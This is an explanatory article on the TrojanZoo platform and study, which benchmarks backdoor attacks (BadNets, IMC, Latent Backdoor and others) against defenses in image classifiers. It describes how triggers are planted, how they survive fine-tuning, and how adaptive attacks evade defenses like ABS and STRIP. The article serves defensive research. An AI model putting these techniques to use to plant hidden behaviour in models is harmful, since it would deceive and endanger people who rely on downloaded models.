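# TrojanZoo: an open-source platform for testing backdoor attacks and defenses in neural networks

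## 2017 to 2020: neural backdoors and the problem of comparing defenses

TrojanZoo is an open-source platform for testing attacks that plant hidden behavior in image-recognition networks, and defenses against those attacks, under the same conditions. Ren Pang, Ting Wang and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, Zhejiang University and Hong Kong Polytechnic University built it and used it for a large experimental study. They posted the study, *TROJANZOO*, in December 2020 (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) and presented a revised version, *TrojanZoo*, at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in June 2022 (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

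### How a backdoor gets into an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". It receives the picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes a probability for every label on the list and returns the most probable one. To set the weights, a training program runs many labeled pictures through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

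Training a neural network takes a lot of computing. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) wrote in *BadNets* that it can take weeks on many processors. They noted that two days before a big conference deadline in 2017, the price of renting a 16-processor machine from Amazon hit its ceiling of $144 an hour. So some people send their data to a cloud company that does the training. Others download a network that a stranger has already trained and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own pictures. A network that can already pick out edges and shapes needs only a few hours on one processor to become good at a new task.

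The second shortcut was common early on. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018), which Ting Wang co-wrote, counted 16,167 machine-learning projects that were active on GitHub in 2016. Of these, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five well-known pre-trained networks. The count covered all kinds of machine learning, although Pang and colleagues quote the figure as a share of deep-learning projects. The share among projects that used neural networks was probably higher.

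Both shortcuts require trusting whoever did the training. A neural backdoor is hidden behavior that a network shows only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose, such as a small patch of pixels. On all other inputs, the network works normally. A network with a backdoor is called a trojan model, and one without is called a benign model.

In *BadNets*, the attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, and changes their labels to the target class, the label the attacker wants stamped images to receive. The attacker then retrains the network on both the ordinary and stamped images. Because all the stamped images contain the trigger, training can lower the loss on them by associating the trigger with the target class. The attack changes only the network's weights and leaves the architecture as the user specified it.

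Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They ran the attack 90 times, once for every pairing of a true digit with a false one. The networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger. On digits without it, their error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network.

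They moved on to American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The trojan model labeled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean inputs, those without the trigger, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the benign model. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

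Most later studies score an attack by the same two quantities. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger added that the model assigns to the target class, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. The clean accuracy drop is how much less accurate the trojan model is than the benign one on clean inputs, here 0.7 percentage points. Pang and colleagues also use "clean accuracy drop" for the accuracy that a model loses when someone applies a defense to it. With ten classes, an attack success rate near 10% means that the trigger has no effect, since a working classifier assigns about a tenth of a balanced set of pictures to any given class anyway.

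A user who checks a downloaded model on held-out pictures will not notice the backdoor, because none of those pictures contains the trigger. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a trojan model for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, a much weaker effect than on the American signs. When the attackers amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor of 20 before releasing the model, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful user might have noticed.

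*BadNets* tested whether a backdoor could survive fine-tuning. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced the Latent Backdoor attack, which uses fine-tuning to activate the backdoor. The attacker plants a backdoor for a class that the published model does not yet have, then removes the traces from the model's final layer. The backdoor becomes active only when a victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it for a task that includes the missing class.

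In 2017 the most popular source of pre-trained networks was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page with 39 models. Gu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could deliver a backdoored model to victims by editing the page. They found 22 linked entries without a checksum, a digital fingerprint that lets users confirm they have the right file. For one further model, the published checksum did not match the file. Gu and colleagues guessed that its author had forgotten to update the checksum, but none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch.

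### The attacker's objective and the trigger formula

*BadNets* is one recipe among many, and Pang and colleagues describe them all as versions of one minimization problem. Let f be the network, x a clean input with the correct label y, r the trigger, and t the target class. Write x ⊕ r for the input with the trigger mixed in, and ℓ for the loss function, which is large when the network's output is far from the given label. The attacker looks for a network, and in some attacks also a trigger, for which the following sum is as small as possible on average:

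ℓ(f(x ⊕ r), t) + λ · ℓ(f(x), y)

The left term is small when the network assigns trigger inputs to the target class, so reducing it raises the attack success rate. The right term is small when the network labels clean inputs correctly, which keeps the model useful enough for someone to adopt. The weight λ balances the two terms. If λ were zero, a network that labeled every picture "speed limit" would be a perfect solution, but any user would reject it after one test. If λ were very large, the trigger would barely influence the network's weights.

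In *BadNets* the share of stamped images in the training data does the work of λ. As that share grew, Gu and colleagues saw errors on trigger inputs fall and errors on clean inputs rise. (In one of their own experiments, on ways of mixing the two kinds of input, Pang and colleagues attach λ to the trigger term instead. A small λ there means a weak push toward the target class.)

An attacker usually wants the trigger to escape human notice too, which is where transparency comes in. The trigger has a mask, which fixes the pixels that it covers, a pattern, which fixes their colors, and a transparency α between 0 and 1. Pixels outside the covered area keep their values. Inside it, each pixel becomes a weighted average:

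new value = α × image value + (1 − α) × trigger value

On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, blending a white trigger into a mid-gray pixel of 0.5 at a transparency of 0.8 gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6, a slightly lighter gray. At a transparency of 0, the trigger completely covers the original pixel and turns it white.

Equation (1) in the paper reverses the two weights, putting 1 − α on the image and α on the trigger. As printed, it would turn the same pixel into 0.9, and a transparency of 0 would leave no trigger in the picture. The experiments cannot have used this version. Pang and colleagues describe a trigger with α = 0.3 as more transparent than one with α = 0. They also report that BadNets, with a three-by-three-pixel patch at α = 0, reached an attack success rate of 90.0% on a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, which would be impossible with no trigger present.

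The slip seems to come from the software, whose documentation defines the corresponding setting, `mark_alpha`, as the *opacity* of the mark, with a default of 1.0. The printed equation is correct if α means opacity, so the error appears to be in the notation and not to affect the measurements. It could still mislead someone who rebuilds the experiments from the equation, because the faint triggers at α = 0.8 would come out nearly solid.

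The mask convention also differs between papers. A mask value of 1 means "keep the original pixel" in TrojanZoo's formula, but it marks the pixels that the trigger replaces in the survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020). The survey's formula also has no transparency setting.

### Why results before 2020 could not be compared

The literature on defenses was still small when Pang and colleagues began. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from nine leading security and AI conferences, lists only seven on backdoor defenses from 2018 through 2020, compared with 51 from 2023 alone. Even so, nobody could have ranked the methods from the published results, and Pang and colleagues give three reasons why.

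Most studies tested a new method against only a few others. The TrojanZoo paper gives the example of STRIP, a 2019 defense that looks for trigger inputs while a model is in use. No one knew whether STRIP could stop Adversarial Backdoor Embedding, a newer attack designed with defenses in mind. The first version of TrojanZoo contained 12 attacks and 15 defenses, which allowed 180 pairings. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the obvious source of ready-made code, had 3 backdoor attacks and 3 defenses at the time, which allowed nine pairings.

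Pang and colleagues add that the two usual scores, attack success rate and clean accuracy drop, give little idea of how an attack trades one against the other. In *BadNets*, replacing the yellow square trigger with a picture of a bomb raised the attack success rate on stop signs from 90.3% to 94.2%, but it also increased the clean accuracy drop caused by the attack from 0.7 to 2.9 points. Whether the bomb is the better trigger depends on how closely the victim checks the model.

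The TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor papers also used triggers of different shape, size and transparency, on different datasets and networks. If one attack scores higher than another, the cause may be a better method or just a more conspicuous trigger. Six months before TrojanZoo, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) had found that backdoor attacks, and the wider family of attacks that tamper with training data, were highly sensitive to the testing setup, and had proposed its own standard benchmarks.

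Defenses were just as sensitive to the test setup. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) re-examined Fine-Pruning, a defense that removes neurons which clean inputs rarely activate. Garg had co-written both *BadNets* and the Fine-Pruning paper. Fine-Pruning had originally succeeded against a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses, but it failed against the same backdoor after Veldanda and Garg retrained the model with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They could test another defense, ABS, on only one of their nine attacks because its developers had released it as a finished program that accepted only one dataset and one network design.

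The remaining complaint is that papers proposing defenses often assumed an attacker who did not know about the defense. A real attacker could read the paper and design around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Veldanda and Garg had listed the same fault among their "pitfalls" two months earlier and showed that such an attack may take little effort. They trained a model whose backdoor needed a yellow triangle and a red square together, and ABS failed to catch it because ABS searches for a single neuron that can switch the backdoor on by itself.

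Pang and colleagues overstate this complaint a little. They name STRIP among the defenses whose tests often assumed a static attacker, yet Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *STRIP* that they evaluated it against several attack variants and adaptive attacks. Even STRIP, though, lacked a test by someone with no stake in the defense. The complaint has still held up well as a description of the field. Abad and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers still almost never test defenses against attackers who know about them.

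Veldanda and Garg also compared defenses side by side and found that none worked against every attack, which had been hard to see from scattered results. They counted a defense as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20%, a generous standard. Fine-Pruning met it for one attack out of nine. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, met it for three, but in two of those cases only because the researchers had told it the target class.

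That comparison makes Pang and colleagues' claim to have built the first open-source platform for evaluating backdoor attacks and defenses seem a little less striking, as do IBM's toolbox and the benchmarks of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which already covered parts of the job. But Veldanda and Garg had tested only five defenses, mostly against variations on *BadNets*. Nobody had yet put the attacks of several research groups into one code base and run each, with the same triggers and networks, against a dozen defenses.

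## December 2020 to June 2022: the platform and what it showed about attacks

### How the software works

TrojanZoo has three parts. The attack library turns benign models and clean inputs into trojan models and trigger inputs. The defense library contains methods for detecting or neutralizing these models and inputs. The analysis engine computes the scores and includes tools for inspecting a model, such as maps of the pixels that most influenced a decision.

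To test the BadNets attack against the Neural Cleanse defense, a TrojanZoo user chooses a dataset and a network design, then runs one script to train a benign model, a second to plant the backdoor, and a third to apply the defense and print the results. The platform's instructions use CIFAR10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and ResNet18, a common 18-layer network. Replacing `badnet` with `imc` in the second command runs a different attack with the same data, network, and number of training rounds, a kind of control that earlier studies had lacked.

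The code comes in two packages. `trojanzoo` defines what any dataset, model, attack or defense must do, and `trojanvision` implements them for images. To add an attack, a programmer writes a class (a template in code) that inherits from the general attack class and changes only what is new. The programmer then adds its name to a registry that the scripts read, without editing any existing files.

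According to TrojanZoo's *attacks* documentation, the general class for backdoor attacks is equivalent to BadNets. The other attacks therefore start from the BadNets training procedure and change parts of it. This keeps incidental differences between attacks small, but the scores are for the TrojanZoo team's versions, which sometimes differ from the originals.

The closest existing project was TrojAI, a contest platform with more than 10,000 trojan models for images and text. Its contestants try to tell trojan models from benign ones without knowing which attack produced them. Pang and colleagues point out that researchers therefore cannot use TrojAI to see which attacks a defense misses, or to build a new attack that gets around the defense.

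The preprint by Pang and colleagues described a TrojanZoo library of 12 attacks and 15 defenses, which fell to 8 attacks and 14 defenses in the 2022 paper. The paper dropped Dynamic Backdoor, which generates varying triggers; Clean-Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor, which both tamper with training images but leave their labels correct; and Blind Backdoor, which tampers with the code that computes the loss. It also dropped one defense, Februus, which paints over the suspicious part of an image. The preprint's experiments had covered only the eight attacks that remained, so dropping the other four removed no results.

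### The eight attacks

The baseline attack, BadNets, uses a trigger that the attacker fixes in advance. Pang and colleagues sort the other seven attacks by four additional things an attacker might do.

A backdoor attack can change the network's architecture. Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor attaches a small extra network that recognizes the trigger and overrides the main network's output. The original weights stay the same, so accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes, but a user who compares the model with its specification can spot the extra network.

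Three attacks optimize some aspect of the trigger. TrojanNN computes a pattern that strongly activates a few chosen neurons, then trains the model to connect the pattern with the target class. Reflection Backdoor disguises the trigger as a reflection of another picture, as in a window pane. Targeted Backdoor moves the trigger around at random during training, so the attacker can later place it wherever it looks natural, for instance as glasses on a face.

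Latent Backdoor is designed to survive fine-tuning. It trains the model so that inputs with the trigger resemble the target class in the inner layers as well as in the final output. According to TrojanZoo's *normal* documentation page, which covers the individual attacks, this version leaves out the transfer to a new task, the main contribution of the original paper. TrojanZoo's results for Latent Backdoor therefore apply to its training method, not to the full attack. The 2022 paper classifies Latent Backdoor as an attack that does not optimize its trigger, although the settings in the paper's appendix include 100 steps of trigger optimization before training.

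Adversarial Backdoor Embedding is an attack that adapts to defenses. The attacker trains a second network to distinguish trigger inputs from clean ones by the activity they cause inside the model, and trains the model to make that activity indistinguishable.

Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC) combines three of the four aims. It optimizes the trigger, and the attacker can also tune the attack to survive fine-tuning and evade defenses. During training, IMC repeatedly adjusts the trigger and the model to suit each other, so that each makes the other more effective. Pang, Wang and several co-authors had published IMC in 2020, so the platform's developers were also evaluating their own attack.

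TrojanZoo's developers had to guess at some details when they rebuilt other people's methods. For Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, they found seven conflicts between the original paper and its authors' code, including the number of layers and the kind of noise in the training images. They consulted the paper's first author, then followed the code on four points and the paper on three.

### Measuring an attack

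TrojanZoo adds four measures to attack success rate and clean accuracy drop. Two of them measure confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer. Trojan misclassification confidence is the average probability of the target class over the trigger inputs that the model misclassified as that class. On ImageNet photographs with an opaque trigger, Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor succeeded every time with an average confidence of 0.50, while TrojanNN succeeded 95.2% of the time with an average confidence of 0.99. Clean classification confidence is the corresponding average for the correct labels of clean inputs.

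The neuron-separation ratio compares the neurons that clean inputs and trigger inputs activate most strongly in the layer just before the output. It equals 1 minus the fraction of these neurons that appear in both sets. If each set has ten neurons and they share five, there are 15 distinct neurons, so the ratio is 1 − 5/15, or about 0.67. The ratio was 0.03 for benign models and between 0.54 and 0.65 for trojan models, a clear separation. Pang and colleagues add that more effective attacks tend to have higher ratios, but the figures barely support this, since Reflection Backdoor had the highest ratio and one of the lower success rates.

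The last measure describes how much clean accuracy an attacker must give up for a higher success rate. Pang and colleagues varied the share of trigger inputs in the training data, plotted the success rate against the drop in clean accuracy, and computed the area under the curve. The curves rise steeply at first, so a small drop in accuracy brings a large gain in success.

Pang and colleagues write that a smaller area indicates a stronger effect of this kind and that IMC has the smallest. The figure in their preprint gives IMC the largest area, 0.966, and Adversarial Backdoor Embedding the smallest, 0.837. A curve that rises early has more area under it, so the text probably has the direction backwards. The area also doesn't reflect how well an attack works, because the researchers rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1. For the same trigger, BadNets and Targeted Backdoor both have an area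 of 0.852, although BadNets succeeds 72.4% of the time and Targeted Backdoor 11.5%.

### The test conditions

The experiments used five datasets. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain images of everyday objects in 10 and 100 classes, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. All three use images of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers kept only 10 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and only 20 people from VGGFace2, a face collection, both at 224 by 224 pixels. The ImageNet task in this study is therefore much easier than the usual one with 1,000 classes.

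Pang and colleagues used ResNet18 for every dataset, and on CIFAR10 they also tried two other common designs, DenseNet121 and VGG13. The benign models' accuracy ranged from 74.0% on CIFAR100 to 98.2% on the traffic signs. For each attack and setting, they made 10 trojan models and tested each on 100 pairs of clean and trigger inputs. They report averages, but the tables for undefended models don't show the spread, so small differences between attacks do not mean much.

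### Faint triggers, large triggers and single pixels

Trigger size had little effect on most attacks. Pang and colleagues enlarged the trigger on CIFAR10 from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels at a transparency of 0.8, while keeping the drop in clean accuracy below 3%. Most success rates rose by less than 10 percentage points. Reflection Backdoor's rose by more than 30, perhaps because a larger patch leaves more room for a recognizable reflection.

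Transparency mattered far more. Most attacks weakened sharply once it passed 0.6, and Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor worked only with a nearly opaque trigger, since its extra network has to recognize the exact pattern. Latent Backdoor and IMC hardly weakened. The table gives attack success rates in percent for four kinds of trigger. Both datasets have ten classes, so chance is about 10%.

| Attack | CIFAR10, 3 × 3, transparency 0.8 | CIFAR10, one pixel, opaque | ImageNet, 3 × 3, opaque | ImageNet, 7 × 7, transparency 0.8 |
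|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4 | 95.1 | 90.0 | 11.4 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 10.3 | not applicable | 100.0 | not applicable |
| TrojanNN | 91.5 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 11.6 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 52.1 | 77.7 | 94.6 | 11.2 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 11.5 | 98.0 | 82.8 | 11.4 |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 74.3 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 12.0 |
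| IMC | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 96.6 |

The rightmost column shows the strongest result for IMC. With a faint 7 × 7 trigger on ImageNet, it reached 96.6%, while every other attack the researchers could run was close to chance. That included Latent Backdoor, which had been perfect on CIFAR10.

Pang and colleagues take the contrast between the datasets as evidence that complex pictures require more conspicuous triggers. They do not rule out a simpler explanation, which is picture size. A 3 × 3 patch covers about 0.9% of a CIFAR10 picture, whereas a 7 × 7 patch covers about 0.1% of an ImageNet picture. On the VGGFace2 faces, which are as large as the ImageNet pictures, they used an opaque patch of 25 × 25 pixels, and seven of the eight attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time.

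They also argue that attacks get harder as the number of classes grows. BadNets did fall from 72.4% on CIFAR10 to 64.5% on CIFAR100, but TrojanNN lost less than two points and Targeted Backdoor doubled its rate to 23.4%. (The figures for traffic signs seem to contain a copying error. Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, which should fail with a faint trigger, has exactly the same score as Adversarial Backdoor Embedding, 68.41%.)

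Pang and colleagues claim in the abstract that "one-pixel triggers often suffice". This is true on CIFAR10 when the pixel is opaque. Five of the seven attacks that can use such a small trigger had success rates above 95%, although the researchers allowed clean accuracy to drop by up to 5% here instead of 3%. The appendix shows that the result is narrow. On ImageNet, they report success rates of about 10% for every attack with a one-pixel trigger, even at a transparency of only 0.3. One-pixel triggers also failed on CIFAR10 at a transparency of 0.8, so the researchers left them out of the comparison of trigger sizes.

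A single pixel is also a much smaller part of an ImageNet picture (one in 50,176) than of a CIFAR10 picture (one in 1,024). The experiments do not separate the effect of picture size from that of transparency. *BadNets* had already shown the basic finding with one-pixel backdoors on handwritten digits, and TrojanZoo extended it to color photographs and several other attacks.

The trigger's shape also mattered. When Pang and colleagues scattered a trigger's nine pixels at random instead of arranging them in a square, BadNets rose from 72.4% to 97.6%. They suggest that free placement gives an attack more possibilities to search through. This explanation fits the results poorly, because BadNets does not search for a trigger, and IMC, which does, fell from 100% to 94.5%.

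### What survives fine-tuning

Pang and colleagues tested five of the attacks against two kinds of fine-tuning. In partial fine-tuning the user trains only a new final classifier and leaves the rest of the network alone. This barely affected the backdoors. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, did much more damage:

| Attack | No fine-tuning | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4 | 72.3 | 30.4 |
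| TrojanNN | 91.5 | 89.6 | 27.1 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2 | 77.0 | 12.4 |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| IMC | 100.0 | 99.9 | 88.7 |

Retraining the whole network on clean pictures is therefore a poor safeguard against Latent Backdoor and IMC. However, the user in this test trained on the same kind of pictures as the attacker, so the network did not have to adjust to a new task. Reflection Backdoor starts at 79.2% in this test but at 52.1% in the comparison of datasets, apparently with the same trigger settings. Pang and colleagues do not explain this difference, and the other four starting values match exactly.

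The type of final classifier mattered less. The researchers replaced the usual single layer with a two-layer network and with three older statistical methods. Latent Backdoor and IMC stayed above 99%, and the largest loss was about 18 points, for Reflection Backdoor. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of such classifiers, which are nearly linear, so a trigger that pushes an image's internal description toward the target class also pushes the final answer that way.

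The ranking of attacks changed when the victim's images differed from the attacker's. With an opaque trigger, no backdoor planted with CIFAR10 worked after a move to ImageNet. From ImageNet to CIFAR10, BadNets kept a success rate of 77.0%, TrojanNN 26.9% and IMC 14.3%, while Reflection Backdoor and Latent Backdoor were at chance. Pang and colleagues conclude that weaker attacks transfer better, possibly because stronger ones fit the attacker's data too closely.

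This conclusion rests mostly on BadNets and on one pair of datasets. Reflection Backdoor was slightly weaker than TrojanNN on ImageNet, yet it transferred worse. The Latent Backdoor result is weak evidence about the original attack, because TrojanZoo's version omits the move to a new task. The conclusion is still useful to defenders, because an attack that dominates a benchmark may be harmless to a victim with different data, while the crude BadNets attack may still do harm.

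### How the attacker trains the model

Attackers usually retrain a benign model. Pang and colleagues found that training a trojan model from scratch "often outperforms" this, but the gains in attack success rate were small, at 2.0 points for Reflection Backdoor, 4.5 for BadNets and 7.4 for TrojanNN. Latent Backdoor and IMC already succeeded 100% of the time, though training from scratch made IMC harder to notice by reducing its clean accuracy drop from 2.8 to 0.9 points.

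How the trigger inputs were mixed into the training data had a larger effect. Networks train on small batches of pictures, and TrojanZoo by default adds trigger inputs to each batch. BadNets reached 72.4% this way, but only 59.3% when the researchers mixed the trigger inputs into the whole dataset, so that the number in each batch varied. The lower figure is more relevant to an attacker who can slip pictures into a victim's data but does not run the training, because that attacker cannot control the batches.

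Vulnerability also depended on network design. ResNet18 was the most vulnerable of the three networks and VGG13 the least, perhaps because connections that help a network pick out useful features also carry the trigger's signal further. Pang and colleagues tried to exploit these connections by changing how IMC's training signal flows through them. This improved the attack by at most 1.8 points, according to the preprint's figure.

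Pang and colleagues' best evidence for IMC's central idea comes from an experiment on BadNets. They built one version with a fixed trigger, one that optimized the trigger before training, and one that optimized the trigger and the model together. Everything else stayed the same, so code quality is unlikely to explain the differences between versions. At a trigger transparency of 0.9, joint optimization raised the success rate by more than 60 percentage points over the fixed trigger. An opaque trigger leaves much less room for improvement, because ordinary BadNets already succeeds more than 93% of the time on CIFAR10.

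## The same study on defenses: which ones worked, and against what

TrojanZoo's 14 defenses fall into four families. Two work on inputs while the model is in use. Input reformation alters every picture before the model classifies it, and input filtering is meant to detect and reject pictures that contain a trigger. The other two work on the model before anyone uses it. Model sanitization retrains the model to weaken any backdoor, and model inspection checks for one. Pang and colleagues tested 12 of the 14, leaving out Activation Clustering and Spectral Signature, two filters that look for unusual patterns of neuron activity.

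The main tests used CIFAR10 models and opaque triggers of 3 × 3 pixels. Without a defense, every attack succeeded at least 93% of the time. For reformation and sanitization, the researchers report how many percentage points each defense takes off the attack success rate and how much it reduces clean accuracy.

### Input reformation

An attacker usually wants trigger inputs to look like ordinary pictures, which limits how much of the picture the trigger can change. Input reformation relies on this limit. The defender alters the whole picture slightly, which may break the trigger while the rest stays recognizable.

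Randomized smoothing adds random noise to 100 copies of a picture and averages the model's answers. It lowered the success rate of Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, whose extra network needs to recognize an exact pattern, by 89.1 points, and that of any other attack by at most 0.5. Down-upsampling, which shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, lowered the success rate of Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor by 89.9 points and Targeted Backdoor by 67.8, but the rest by only 0.2 to 5.4.

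But both defenses ran at mild settings. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1% of the brightness range, and the shrinking only reduced pictures to 95% of their size. An opaque patch can easily survive that. Stronger settings might have worked better, but they would presumably have lowered clean accuracy by more than the 0.3 to 0.6 points that smoothing did.

Manifold projection makes a bigger change, passing each picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. This tends to blur unusual details such as triggers. Pang and colleagues write that it seems "generically effective against all the attacks", but their table contradicts this. Manifold projection lowered the success rate of Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor by 87.8 points and Reflection Backdoor by 78.6, but BadNets by only 6.0 and Adversarial Backdoor Embedding by 4.6. BadNets,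 the simplest attack in the study, still succeeded 87% of the time. The defense also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points.

### Model sanitization

Adversarial retraining comes from work on a related attack, in which the attacker makes tiny, carefully computed changes to a picture to cause an error. The defender retrains the model on such pictures with their correct labels, so that small changes no longer alter its answer. The defender hopes the model will then ignore the trigger as it ignores other small changes.

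This was the only defense in the first two families that worked against all eight attacks. It lowered their success rates by 83 to 100 percentage points. Seven ended up within a point of 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The eighth, Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, fell to exactly 0%, which the paper does not explain. The defense also reduced clean accuracy by 10 to 11 points and took almost five hours of computing per model.

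Fine-pruning removes the neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them, and then fine-tunes the model on clean pictures. It cut the success rates of BadNets, TrojanNN, Reflection Backdoor and Adversarial Backdoor Embedding to between 10% and 14%, while clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. Three other attacks still succeeded 59% to 73% of the time, although the rate fell by 38.0 points for Targeted Backdoor, 27.6 for Latent Backdoor and 26.9 for IMC.

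Pang and colleagues mention only Latent Backdoor and IMC as exceptions. They explain that both optimize over all the neurons, not just a selected few, so pruning does not remove the backdoor. This explanation does not account for Targeted Backdoor, which only changes the position of its trigger during training.

By the 20% standard that Veldanda and Garg used, fine-pruning defeated five of the eight attacks here, compared with one of nine in their study. They also found that its success depended on how the attacker trained the model, so neither count shows how well it works in general. It is unclear how much the pruning itself contributes, because retraining the whole network without pruning produced a similar pattern in the fine-tuning test, though that test used fainter triggers.

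Pang and colleagues conclude from these results that defenses of this kind trade accuracy for robustness, and that sanitization works "at the cost of significant accuracy drop". That is true of adversarial retraining, but fine-pruning did about as well against five attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Manifold projection reduced accuracy as much as adversarial retraining did and was far less effective. Only a user who wants protection against every attack on the list faces the trade-off.

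The accuracy table also includes a benign model put through the same defenses. Adversarial retraining lowered its accuracy by 11.1 points and manifold projection by 11.2, so users who apply these defenses lose about as much accuracy on a clean model as on a trojan one. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) made a stricter comparison by training benign counterparts of trojan models with the same settings. Fine-pruning lowered a benign model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by 0.28 points with all of it. TrojanZoo's list of settings includes a pruning ratio of 0.95 but not the amount of clean data, so the small accuracy loss in its table for fine-pruning may not apply to a user who has only a few pictures.

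### Input filtering

STRIP relies on the trigger influencing the model's prediction more than the rest of the picture does. It blends each incoming picture half and half with each of 64 clean pictures and checks how uncertain the predictions are. If the prediction stays the same with high confidence whatever the other picture contains, the input probably has a trigger. NEO covers one part of the picture at a time and looks for a spot where covering it changes the prediction.

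Pang and colleagues measured the share of trigger inputs that each filter caught, with false alarms allowed on 5% of clean inputs. STRIP caught 99% of IMC's trigger inputs and 91% of Latent Backdoor's, but no more than 34% for any other attack. It caught only 7% for BadNets and 7% for Adversarial Backdoor Embedding, which nobody had tested against STRIP before. STRIP's blending makes the trigger half transparent, so it works best against backdoors that still respond to a faint trigger.

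The weak results look worse in the appendix, which reports that only 41% of the inputs STRIP flagged in the BadNets test contained a trigger. The test had equal numbers of clean and trigger inputs, so if STRIP caught 7 in 100 trigger inputs, it also flagged about 10 in 100 clean ones. It was therefore more likely to flag a clean input than one with a trigger. The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 10%, not 5%, for every attack.

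NEO caught between 23% and 36% of trigger inputs for seven of the attacks and 64% for Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor. The appendix figures imply that it flagged no clean pictures for five attacks but about two thirds of them for Targeted Backdoor, so its false-alarm rate was not 5% either.

Some defenses are also too slow for uses such as reading traffic signs from a car. The paper describes the running time of most defenses as marginal, which fits STRIP at 0.18 seconds. But NEO took 7.7 seconds and manifold projection took 24, and the paper defines running time for their two families of defenses as time per input.

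### Model inspection

Most of the inspection tools look for a shortcut. In a trojan model, a small patch is enough to turn any picture into the target class, while turning it into another class should take a much larger change. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest such patch for every class. Yao (2020), in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, a dissertation by one of its developers, gives the quantity that the search minimizes:

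ℓ(t, f(x with patch)) + λ · (size of patch)

The left term is small when the model classifies the patched picture as class t, and the right term penalizes large patches. The tool adjusts λ during the optimization so that the model classifies more than 99% of clean pictures as t once the patch is added.

The tool then checks whether one class has an unusually small patch. It takes the median patch size across all classes and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the resulting anomaly index as:

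anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Suppose a five-class model has patch sizes of 9, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The median is 45 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 5, which is multiplied by the standard factor of 1.4826 to give about 7.4. The smallest patch is 36 below the median, so its class has an anomaly index of 36 / 7.4, or about 4.9. Neural Cleanse counts any index above 2 as a backdoor. In Yao's tests, all six trojan models scored above 3 and their benign counterparts scored below 2.

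Pang and colleagues, like Yao, say that a class with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an anomaly. This overstates the threshold's reliability. If the patch sizes of a benign model followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. With ten classes, the threshold would flag roughly one benign model in five.

Among the other tools, TABOR adds further penalties to the search, and DeepInspect uses a second network to generate candidate patches. ABS stimulates neurons one by one, looks for any that raise the score of a single class regardless of the picture, and builds a trigger from them. NeuronInspect compares heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced a model's answer.

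ABS scored above 2 for all seven attacks it could handle. Neural Cleanse did so for six of the eight, missing IMC (1.66) and Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor (0.04), and TABOR missed the same two. DeepInspect and NeuronInspect did not reach 2 for any attack. These scores are averages over ten models, and some are close to 2. TABOR's 2.01 for Latent Backdoor has a standard deviation of 0.63, so TABOR probably missed several of those models.

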